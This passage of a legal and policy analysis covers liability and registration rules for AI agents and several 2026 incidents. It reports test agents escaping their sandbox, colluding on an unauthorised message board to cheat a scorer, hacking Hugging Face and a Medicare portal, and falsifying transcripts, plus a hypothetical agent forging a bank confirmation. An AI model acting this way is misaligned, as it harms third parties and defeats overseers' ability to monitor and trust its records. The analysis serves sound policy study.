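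Fines are a more gradual penalty. The FTC would have to treat each affected user as a separate violation. A fine of $50 per violation would then cost a provider $500 if ten users were affected and $10 million if 200,000 were.

Under Warner's draft, platforms "may" deny access to an agent whose provider hasn't registered, or to one that repeatedly facilitates fraud, but they don't have to refuse agents whose providers have been removed from the register. A platform that earns money from an agent's purchases might prefer to keep it. Hadfield's duty to check would discourage that choice, whereas Warner's draft relies on the platform's own interest and on the FTC pursuing the provider. The draft would at least require NIST to identify or develop standards for checking an agent's registration and communicating revocations in real time.

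Under the draft, platforms could also refuse agents that fail their privacy and security standards. The platform would have to give the provider its reasons and report the refusal to the FTC. The provider would have a provisional 14 days to fix the problem, during which the platform could keep the agent out. The provider could also appeal to the FTC, which could restore access if the refusal was arbitrary or the platform's evidence didn't support it. This appeal would not cover refusals for repeated fraud, but users, platforms and agents could use a general complaints procedure.

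Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, questions whether anyone can enforce the duties. Keeping agents faithful to their users, and verifying that they stay so, is a very hard technical problem. Even cooperative providers may not fully control their agents' behaviour, so a provider may attest to compliance in good faith and be wrong. Goodman also notes that the European Union has struggled to enforce similar access rules against Meta and Apple.

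The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) identifies two other gaps in the introduced bill. The bill doesn't settle who bears the loss when an authenticated agent does something its user never authorised, such as booking a far more expensive hotel than the user expected. It also doesn't address agents that control a user's browser and appear to the platform as the user. Such an agent could keep shopping after the FTC had removed its provider, unless the platform could tell it from a person.

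Warner cited the July break-in at Hugging Face when he introduced the bill. The bill's registration rules would have done little to prevent that attack, because they cover agents that users authorise to act for them on large platforms, and the OpenAI agents involved were taking part in a test. The Secure AI Development Act, another bill in Warner's package, is more relevant to the attack because it would require developers to test advanced models securely before release.

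### Which schemes could punish the forgery?

Estonia's agent code and Singapore's domain names would only identify agents. In the timber case, the joinery could not get an Estonian code. A domain name could help the supplier prove that the joinery's agent sent the forged bank confirmation, but a court would still have to impose any penalty.

China's regulators could impose a sanction in a sensitive sector through a recall, rather than through the proposed registration platforms. Buying oak for a workshop is closer to the office work that the Opinions leave to companies and industry bodies. A marketplace with rules against forged payments might bar the joinery, but the Opinions don't guarantee this.

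Warner's bill is the only one of the four plans that connects registration directly to a sanction. It would not apply to the joinery if the sale took place on the timber merchant's own website. On a large platform, the joinery would count as the provider because it runs the agent for itself, and the FTC could remove it from the register for violating a duty in the bill. But those duties protect the agent's user, which is also the joinery, so the FTC would have to argue that the forgery foreseeably harmed the joinery by exposing it to a lawsuit. The draft leaves fraud against other businesses to a group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals after the law passed.

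## Who should pay when an agent causes harm?

No existing register could punish the timber fraud, so the supplier would have to recover its $40,000 through ordinary liability law. It can't sue the agent, which isn't a legal person. It has to find a person or company that is legally liable and able to pay.

### Contract

The simplest claim is for the price of the oak, which the joinery received, used and never paid for. This claim can succeed even if no human at the joinery agreed to the order. Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a US court can't refuse to enforce a contract solely because an "electronic agent" helped to form it, provided that the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. The Act defines an electronic agent as a program that acts or responds without a person reviewing each step, which Baker McKenzie (2026) considers broad enough to cover modern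 AI agents. According to Proskauer, every state except New York has also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which has similar rules.

In Moffatt v. Air Canada (2024), a Canadian tribunal likewise held the airline responsible for a wrong answer its website chatbot gave a customer, rejecting the airline's argument that the chatbot itself was responsible. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026) predicts that US courts will reach the same result.

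To claim the price under its contract, the supplier doesn't have to show that anybody was careless or could have foreseen the forgery, so contract is its best claim against the joinery. But the joinery has only $6,000, and the supplier has no contract with the developer. A stranger would be even worse off: if the agent had broken into somebody's server while looking for oak prices, the server's owner would have no contract with anyone involved.

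### Agency law

Agency law governs when one person is liable for another's acts. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt discusses two rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of US law. A principal is liable for an agent's wrongful act if the act was within the agent's actual authority or the principal later ratified it. A principal is also liable for harm caused by its own negligence in selecting, training or supervising the agent.

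The joinery's owner authorised the agent to buy oak cheaply, not to forge documents, so the supplier would struggle to show that the agent had actual authority. The supplier would have a better argument if the owner had discovered the forgery while the oak was still in the yard and used the oak anyway, because a court might treat that as ratification.

An AI agent may not count as an agent under these rules. Dickinson Wright points out that the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it. An employer can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee was pursuing private business. On this view, the joinery couldn't use that defence, because a tool has no business of its own.

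Kolt uses agency law as a model for new rules, but doesn't claim that it already applies to AI agents and warns against copying it too closely. Because a principal's liability depends partly on how much control it has over its agent, operators might escape liability by not controlling their agents. For example, a joinery that never read its agent's messages could be safer from lawsuits than one that checked them every day.

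### Negligence and strict liability

In a negligence claim, the victim must show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. US judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would have prevented. In the earlier example, a $2,000 review of payment documents cut the joinery's yearly chance of a forgery from 20% to 2%. With $40,000 at stake, the review prevents an expected loss of $7,200, so skipping it looks careless. The owner could reply that a nine-person workshop could not have known those percentages.

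Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) reports that lawsuits against AI companies over hacking by agents would most likely rely on negligence, and that more frequent incidents would make the harm easier to call foreseeable. *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* (Hawthorne, 2026) notes that leaders of AI companies have said that even the most sophisticated safeguards may not stop agents from taking unauthorised actions that harm third parties. A victim could quote these statements to show that the developer foresaw the harm. The developer could also quote them to argue that no reasonable precaution would have prevented the harm, but would then have to explain why releasing the agent was reasonable.

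Kolt questions whether the law should require harm to be foreseeable at all when agents are so unpredictable. Under that requirement, victims of the most surprising behaviour are the least likely to receive compensation.

Under strict liability, a defendant pays for the harm it causes even if it took every reasonable precaution. The supplier could recover from the developer by proving that the model caused the forgery and the loss. At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers (Roll Call, *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents*, 2026).

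In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, thinks courts are unlikely to take this step by themselves, at least when judges see AI as socially useful. Without it, victims would have to prove negligence in a company's testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the industry is still working out what reasonable practice is. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards stronger controls, as it has in computer security.

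### Product liability

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product. In Garcia v. Character Technologies (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims against an AI chatbot company to proceed. A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability to AI systems nationwide. According to a summary from the Senate Judiciary Committee, victims and attorneys general could sue developers over defective design, failure to warn, broken express warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. A deployer could be liable if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it.

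If the joinery had done neither, the supplier's claim under the bill would be against the developer. A model that forges bank documents to save money sounds defective. But the developer might reply that it does so once in a million purchases and that nobody knows how to build a better one. To challenge that, the supplier would need test results that only the developer has. Existing US product liability law also often excludes purely financial losses, and a court might treat an unpaid invoice as one.

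### Criminal law

A prosecutor would struggle to prove fraud, because nobody at the joinery or the developer knew about the forgery. According to an analysis in Just Security, the unpredictability of generative AI may shield developers because the law typically requires proof that a defendant acted knowingly or willfully.

The same difficulty affects hacking cases. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) prohibits intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and victims who lose at least $5,000 can also sue under it. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) ask in *AI Gone Rogue* whether the Act reaches a company whose agents broke into another company's systems with no direct human instruction. Ohm told the Senate hearing that having to prove intent, a standard written for human perpetrators, could limit such laws.

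The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis would avoid this problem by treating an AI system's conduct as the conduct of the firm that controls it and benefits from it. An essay in Tech Policy Press objects that a company with excellent safeguards would then be as guilty as one with none, and recommends a new corporate offence instead. The timber case supports the objection. If a court inferred that the sub-agent meant to deceive the supplier, Diamantis's rule could make the joinery guilty of fraud even if its owner had carefully supervised every purchase.

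### Operator, developer or user?

Several parties contribute to what an agent does, and each can blame the others. Kolt suggests considering who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to repair it, instead of trying to measure each party's fault.

The argument for making the operator pay is that it chose the agent's task and limits. The joinery told its agent to buy as cheaply as possible, let it handle payment documents and decided that no human would check them. The developer can't inspect every workshop that uses its model. The joinery also keeps the savings when the agent finds cheap oak. If the developer paid for every forgery, the joinery would lose nothing by removing all its checks.

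The developer can prevent harm on a much larger scale. Suppose 10,000 firms run purchasing agents on one model, and each spends $2,000 a year reviewing documents, for a total of $20 million a year. If the developer could make forgery equally rare by spending $5 million on training, that would be a quarter of what the firms spend in the first year. The developer also has the results of its own safety tests, and usually far more money than its customers. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, argued more simply at the September hearing that agents are products, so the people who make them recklessly should be responsible for the damage.

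Users are people who ask an agent for something without running it themselves, such as a traveller who tells an airline's assistant to find a cheap flight. They should pay when they conceal what they are doing. Someone who uses a shopping agent to test stolen credit cards knows about the crime, while the operator and developer may see only ordinary purchases. But most users can't read the safety tests, change the model or pay for a large loss, so there is little reason to make them pay for an agent's unexpected behaviour.

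A court can also split the damages among several parties. Kolt cites work by Miriam Buiten, who favours shared liability because neither developers nor users fully control autonomous systems. For the timber supplier, the exact shares matter less than whether it can collect the whole $40,000 from either company. If it can, the developer pays the full amount and then tries to recover the joinery's share, so the developer rather than the supplier bears the risk that the joinery has no money.

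### When the operator can't pay

An operator with few assets has little reason to be careful. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of causing $10 million of harm, and a $2 million precaution would reduce that chance to 10%. The precaution is well worth buying because it cuts expected harm by $4 million, from $5 million to $1 million.

An operator with $1 million in assets can't lose more than that, however much harm its agent does. The precaution would cost $2 million and reduce the operator's expected loss by only $400,000, from $500,000 to $100,000, so the operator skips it. Higher damages wouldn't change this decision, because the operator couldn't pay them. The precaution becomes worthwhile only when an operator has more than $5 million at stake (0.4 × $5 million = $2 million).

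Compulsory insurance can change whether an operator buys the precaution. If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, full cover costs $5 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. An operator that buys the $2 million precaution therefore spends $3 million in total instead of $5 million.

| Rule | What the precaution saves whoever decides | Does it pay to spend $2 million? |
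|---|---|---|
| The operator is liable and has $1 million | $0.4 million | No |
| The operator must also carry $3 million of cover | $1.6 million | No |
| The operator must carry $10 million of cover | $4 million | Yes |
| The operator must carry $10 million of cover, but the insurer can't tell who takes precautions | Nothing | No |
| The developer is liable for all the harm | $4 million | Yes |

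With $3 million of cover, an operator that takes the precaution saves $1.2 million in premiums and $400,000 in its own expected losses, which is still less than the precaution costs. A legal minimum for cover therefore has to be high enough that the precaution saves the operator more than it costs. Insurers also need to check what operators do, or careful and careless operators will pay the same premium. Logs and registers would help, although an operator can change an agent's instructions the day after an inspection.

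Some operators won't have $3 million for the precaution and the premium, and an operator that can't expect its agent to earn that much won't deploy it. That is a good result if the agent would harm the public more than it is worth, but a bad one if insurers are overcharging because they have too little experience with agents to price the risk. Insurers may also worry that one fault in a popular model could lead thousands of customers to claim in the same week.

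Developer liability works without an insurer if the developer has at least $10 million. If the precaution is a change to the model, the developer makes it. If only the operator can take the precaution, for example by having a human approve payments, the developer can make it a condition of service or charge more to customers who refuse. Either is much harder for a developer that publishes its model for anyone to download. A start-up with $1 million would have as little reason to pay for precautions as the operator in the example.

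The joinery faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It has only $6,000 to lose, so reviewing payment documents saves it an expected $1,080 a year in damages, less than the $2,000 cost. If it had to insure against the full $40,000, the yearly premium would be $8,000 without the review and $800 with it. The review would then save more than it costs, and the supplier would get its money.

### The law in Europe and California

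The European Union's new Product Liability Directive is due to apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but they don't have to prove negligence. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult.

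*Future Proof The Authority Stack*, from the insurance website Insure Your Agent, lists deployers among those who may be liable, but the directive covers only manufacturers, importers, some other suppliers and anyone who substantially modifies a product. A business that just uses somebody else's agent is therefore not normally liable under it.

The timber supplier could not use the directive against anyone, because its loss is an unpaid invoice to another company. Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury and certain damage to property or data.

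The AI Liability Directive might have helped the supplier more. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 to make negligence claims involving AI easier to prove, partly by letting courts presume in some cases that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. A supplier in the EU therefore has to rely on national contract and negligence law, which varies between countries.

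California's AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, rules out one defence. PYMNTS reports that the law stops any defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from blaming the AI itself for the harm. In a California court, neither the joinery nor the developer could escape liability by arguing that the sub-agent had acted autonomously.

But AB 316 doesn't make either of them liable. The supplier would still have to prove its claim, and each company could argue that the forgery was unforeseeable or that the other was more at fault. *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own* (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Stanford white paper that defends the principle behind the law, which is that an AI system's autonomy should not by itself leave a victim with nobody to hold responsible.

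### The AI Agent Accountability Act

On 1 October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced a bill aimed at agents that hack. The bill would not cover the forged bank confirmation, but it could apply if the sub-agent had instead broken into the supplier's accounts and marked the invoice as paid.

The bill sets different mental-state requirements for operators and developers. According to MeriTalk, it would apply parts of the CFAA to operators that knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes damage or loss through hacking. On this wording, a prosecutor would have to prove that the joinery knew it was running the agent, but perhaps not that it knew about the break-in. Whose recklessness counts is less clear, because recklessness normally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, and the law doesn't recognise an agent's state of mind. Hawley's earlier outline,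 reported in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, would make users liable for deploying agents recklessly. If courts read the bill the same way, they would look at the joinery's own conduct, such as giving the agent an administrator's password after earlier warnings.

Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack. A developer can have reason to know of a risk without having thought about it, so this standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness. After the hacking incidents of 2026, the developer of a leading model could hardly deny knowing what it can do. Most cases would therefore depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, the same unsettled question that Calo sees in negligence law. The question is more serious here because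 Murphy wants the heads of big AI companies to face prison. Defendants could fairly complain that nobody had told them in advance which safeguards were enough.

The US attorney general and state attorneys general could sue to block operators and developers that commit, attempt or conspire to commit a hacking offence under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). This would help where damages don't work, because a court order can stop an agent before it causes a loss, even if the operator has no money.

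The bill has not become law, and Dickinson Wright still described it as a proposal on 9 November. *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) reported on 1 October that the senators had introduced it, but Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, said only that they had announced it. In mid-October, Congress was out of session until after the November elections, according to *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers* (The Straits Times). President Trump has repeatedly rejected additional AI regulation, and most Republicans at the September hearing were more concerned about competition with China.

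Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a "CLAIM Act" that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers whose agents cause harm.

### Contracts that shift the risk

While legislators discuss making developers pay, some developers are using contracts to pass the risk to their customers. Dickinson Wright reports that a major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. Kim (2026) expects terms of service, which companies write without negotiation, to be the most common way of regulating AI in the near term. But a review described in Lathrop GPM's *What Are Agentic AI Systems?* found that most agent platforms used standard disclaimers and few addressed the particular risks of agents.

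Providers can also use contracts to define their relationship with customers. A human agent who acts for a client must meet a high standard of care, so companies that offer purchasing agents may prefer to call themselves independent contractors, according to Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025). Others might accept some of an agent's duties to win customers' trust, or pay another company to take them on. The payments industry already has "merchants of record", which accept some liability for sales made through other businesses.

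If the contract made the joinery solely responsible, the joinery would have trouble recovering anything from the developer. The timber supplier never signed that contract, so it could still sue the developer. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, quoted by PYMNTS, says that such terms don't bind consumers or regulators, and that courts may look closely at a disclaimer from a company that designed or controlled the agent.

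A developer can protect itself further with an indemnity, a customer's promise to repay whatever the developer has to pay to others. The promise is worth no more than the customer can pay. In the $10 million example, an operator with $1 million could repay at most that amount, and the developer would bear the other $9 million. The precaution would still save the developer $3.6 million, so the developer would have good reason to spend the $2 million.

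A bank with $50 million, by contrast, could repay everything it owed under an indemnity, so the developer would save nothing by taking the precaution and the bank would save the full $4 million. That works well if the bank can take the precaution itself, such as by limiting the agent's access to accounts. If the precaution requires retraining the model, the bank can only ask the developer to do it or find another supplier, and the bank may have little choice if every large developer uses the same terms.

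Some proposals would limit these contracts. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act* includes a title on "unconscionable liability limitations". The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns for AI safety, has published a model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forces others to indemnify them. It would also prohibit liability waivers and forced arbitration, and give victims six years to sue after discovering an injury. The developer would have to pay for the precaution or for the harm, even if its customer were a bank. But the ban on indemnity could prevent a developer from recovering its losses from a bank that had carelessly given an agent access to every account.

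## How did existing institutions respond when agents misbehaved in 2026?

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems several times, which gave courts and regulators a chance to use existing laws. By early December, no penalty had become public in any of the three cases below.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare statistics portal, Australia | Unnamed organisation, Spain |
|---|---|---|---|
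| Act | Around the weekend of 11–12 July | 19 June | Not public |
| Detection | By Hugging Face in the week of 13 July; by OpenAI on 19 July | By OpenAI, no later than 12 August | By the organisation; date not public |
| Attribution | 20 July, to OpenAI | No later than 12 August, by OpenAI itself | Attacker not publicly named |
| Disclosure | By Hugging Face on 16 July; by OpenAI on 21 July | To the agency on 10 September; to the public on 24 September | To the public on 14 September |
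| Sanction | None; California has sued and the EU reportedly plans proceedings | None known; a taskforce is considering whether there was an offence | None known |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, using weaker safeguards than in its public products. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access, but they got online and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous agent system carried out the whole attack. At the time, Hugging Face had told the police but didn't know who was running the agents or which model they used.

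At first, OpenAI didn't know who the attackers were either. On 19 July an alert led its security team to unusual activity on its own network. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI then asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and realised that its own agents were the attackers.

OpenAI took about nine days from the start of the break-in to discover that it was responsible, partly because the agents were not identifiable as OpenAI's. The agents were still active during that time, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes them attacking OpenAI's own research network between 13 and 19 July. If Hugging Face had been able to trace the intrusion to OpenAI upon finding it, OpenAI might have stopped the tests several days sooner.

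In an earlier delay, OpenAI knew whose agents were involved, but the people who could have acted on the warning signs didn't have the same information as the people who had seen them. In late May an OpenAI team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, and the tests resumed.

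For its own investigation, Hugging Face had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, a downloadable model.

It is unclear what will come of the report to the police. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent. A prosecutor would face the same difficulty as in the timber case, where no human intended the fraud.

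OpenAI imposed the fastest restriction when it quarantined the model mainly responsible and delayed some training runs. These measures incapacitated the agents, but the company chose them without an order from anyone outside it.

### An investigation on OpenAI's terms

OpenAI let staff from outside organisations examine what the agents had done: METR, which evaluates the abilities and risks of AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The agents' main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored. They recognised that the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group cheat.

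These findings have better support than most claims about the case. The investigators took no payment and received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But they spent only six days at OpenAI, which asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes. The warning signs in May and OpenAI's response to the attack were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although Wijk and colleagues say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions.

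The transcripts were not entirely reliable either, because agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of those the investigators evaluated, apparently while testing ways to fool the automated scorer. This supports Kühlewind and Birkholz's proposal to store audit records separately from the agent.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR would like independent researchers to investigate serious misbehaviour. They would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* wants the law to require such investigations when misbehaviour exceeds a set level of severity, on the model of the National Transportation Safety Board,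 which investigates air crashes in the United States.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges under its Unfair Competition Law that OpenAI misled the public about the safety of its testing and let agents enter other organisations' systems without authorisation. It also alleges a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim requires the state to show that an agent intended anything.

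California has to show what OpenAI did, and much of that is still in dispute. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The state also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs of the agents' escape, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI's own account of what its staff saw in late May partly supports this. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety. No court has ruled on any of these allegations.

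Bonta called the attack one of 80 known incidents. The complaint says OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. NPR notes that the figure exceeds what OpenAI had disclosed publicly, so the state's investigation obtained information that voluntary disclosure hadn't provided.

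Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. An OpenAI spokesperson also pointed to stronger safeguards and the reports the company had published since July. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their systems also hacked into places they shouldn't have. Those incidents wouldn't excuse OpenAI, but a judgment against it alone would not change the other companies' testing unless they acted to avoid being sued themselves.

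California wants penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The complaint names two OpenAI entities, so if a court counted 80 violations by each, they would owe $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. If it counted a million misled customers as a million violations by each, the total would be $5 billion. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to work out how much profit came from a failed test. A court order to change how OpenAI tests its models could therefore matter more than the money.

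### Enquiries in Brussels and London

OpenAI and Anthropic both informed the European Commission of the incidents before the public found out, officials say in Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic's Claude models had hacked into three companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The Commission later sent OpenAI and Anthropic two requests for information each and received the replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026).

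On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing anonymous sources, that the European Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

The European Commission can fine a developer that breaches the EU's AI Act up to 3% of its yearly worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act exempts some research done before a product's release, which may cover work on the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because that model was for internal use only. But developers of the most powerful models must still assess and reduce the risks of developing them, so the Commission could treat the escapes as a failure to do that. OpenAI may also argue that it can't be fined for the break-in because the Commission's power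 to impose these fines began only on 2 August, three weeks later.

Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, was only monitoring the incidents in August, according to LBC's *UK data watchdog monitors rogue AI agents after multiple hacking incidents*. By October the ICO had made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the government's AI Security Institute about recent tests and deployments of agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "the fact AI agents act with autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance".

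Like California's AB 316, that position removes a defence without establishing that anyone broke the law. The ICO's powers also depend on personal data, so it could do little about an agent that stole only software. It has since finished collecting evidence on agents, and *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers* (Malcolm, 2026) promises guidance in spring 2027.

### Australia's Medicare portal

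Slow reporting was a bigger problem in Australia. During an internal test, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament.

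The public learned of the breach 97 days after it happened. OpenAI needed up to 54 of those days to find it, during a review of billions of test and training runs. It then took at least 29 days to tell Services Australia, and the government took another 14 to tell the public. (These are Australian dates. Some accounts, such as TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026), date the breach to 18 June and OpenAI's discovery of it to 11 August.)

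OpenAI said it spent the time between discovering the breach and giving notice of it "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The company then emailed a mailbox meant for security tips from the public, where no one noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and Australia's senior cybersecurity officials learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

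The delay came from poor detection on both sides and the lack of a clear deadline for telling the victim, not from a missing identifier. Services Australia hadn't noticed the breach, so it wasn't looking for a culprit, and by 12 August OpenAI knew that its own agent was responsible. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, report that the Australian investigation would also examine why government systems had missed the intrusion.

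In Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact of the agent's actions "relatively minor", because the portal held aggregated statistics and no patient records. He also described the agent's dealings with the websites of three other public bodies as normal. But according to the later account, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from one of them, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, before turning to Medicare.

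Unclear liability affects the current response, though there is no sign it caused the delay. Australian law prohibits computer intrusions, but a taskforce is still considering whether anyone committed an offence and whether the law suits AI agents. The government also plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

### A data breach in Spain

The Spanish Data Protection Agency (AEPD) announced in a blog post its first notification of a personal data breach by an AI agent. IT Masters Mag's *AEPD confirma el primer ciberataque con AI en España* dates the post to 14 September. The agent altered personal data and gained access to other people's invoices. A person chose the target and started the agent, according to Infobae's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos analiza un posible ataque* (2026). Telecinco's *La Agencia Española de Protección de Datos notifica el primer ataque* (2026)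 reports that the agency described the agent as an instrument that a third party had used. Existing criminal law fits such a case fairly well, because someone who sends an agent to break into a system intends the break-in.

The facts come from the organisation under attack, and the agency said it had to analyse them before drawing conclusions. It did not name the attacker, the victim or the model. It said that the use of a well-known language model didn't mean the provider's systems had been at fault or that anyone had designed the tool for crime. The main obstacle here may well be that no one has identified the attacker, but the agency has not said whether anyone has.

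A reporting duty did at least bring the breach to a regulator's attention. ISMS Forum's *Guía [práctica] para la gestión de brechas de datos personales*, a guide for Spanish companies, explains that European organisations have 72 hours to report a personal data breach. The duty falls on whoever holds the data, in this case the victim. The victim could also be fined if its security was inadequate, even if the attacker is never found and pays nothing. A notification doesn't necessarily lead to proceedings. Spain's data protection agency received more than 2,700 notifications in 2025, according to AEPD's *Boletín Informativo Nº42* (2026).

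### Who had to report what?

Several reporting duties already cover incidents like these, but each has a different trigger:

| Rule | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law | The organisation that holds the data | A breach of personal data likely to put people at risk | 72 hours after learning of it |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | A serious incident | Without undue delay |
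| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger |
| US state breach laws | Companies that hold the data | Exposure of certain personal information | Varies by state |
| US securities rules | Public companies | A cybersecurity incident that matters to investors | Four business days after the company decides that it does |

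SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closest to a general duty for American developers to report what their models do, but it defines a critical safety incident narrowly. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face or in Australia. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring can also count, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. California could argue that agents that falsified their transcripts met this definition, though OpenAI could reply that the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer.

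Even when SB 53 applies, the developer must report the incident only to California's Office of Emergency Services, and the law doesn't require it to tell the victim. The law's publication requirement may be easier to enforce. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish how they assess the risk of their technology escaping human control, and violations can cost up to $1 million each, according to a Reuters explainer carried by CNA.

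The main gap in US law, according to the same explainer, is that a company may have no clear duty to disclose alarming behaviour it discovers in a test if the behaviour exposed no personal data, affected no investors and harmed no consumers. The Medicare breach shows that even entering a government computer without permission can fall into this gap, since the agent took no personal data. One federal bill would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Depending on its wording, the bill might have covered what OpenAI's team saw in May.

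### Would a register have helped?

A register would have helped less in these cases than in the timber fraud. The agents that entered Hugging Face and the Medicare portal belonged to a known developer that was testing its own models. They were not trying to buy anything, so a seller's duty to check for registration would not have stopped them. An agent that breaks in with stolen credentials can also leave out its identifier.

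Identifiers could still have saved some time. If OpenAI's network had automatically signed everything its agents sent out, Hugging Face might have recognised the source within hours, unless the agents had hidden it by working through other companies' computers. In Australia, the agent first visited the portal for routine access to statistics. If that visit had been signed, Services Australia could have searched its logs for OpenAI's agents as soon as it read about the July break-in, weeks before OpenAI's email.

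Revocation would have been a poor sanction. Removing the test agents from a register would have barely affected OpenAI, because no customers used them, while removing OpenAI itself would have cut off the agents of all its innocent customers. An order to stop a particular kind of test until the developer fixes its safeguards fits the breach better, and a court can issue one without a register.

The Spanish attacker probably wouldn't have registered. If the attacker used a model hosted by its provider, the provider's customer records may be the better lead, as long as the provider verified its customers' identities.

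### Enforcing old laws or building new institutions

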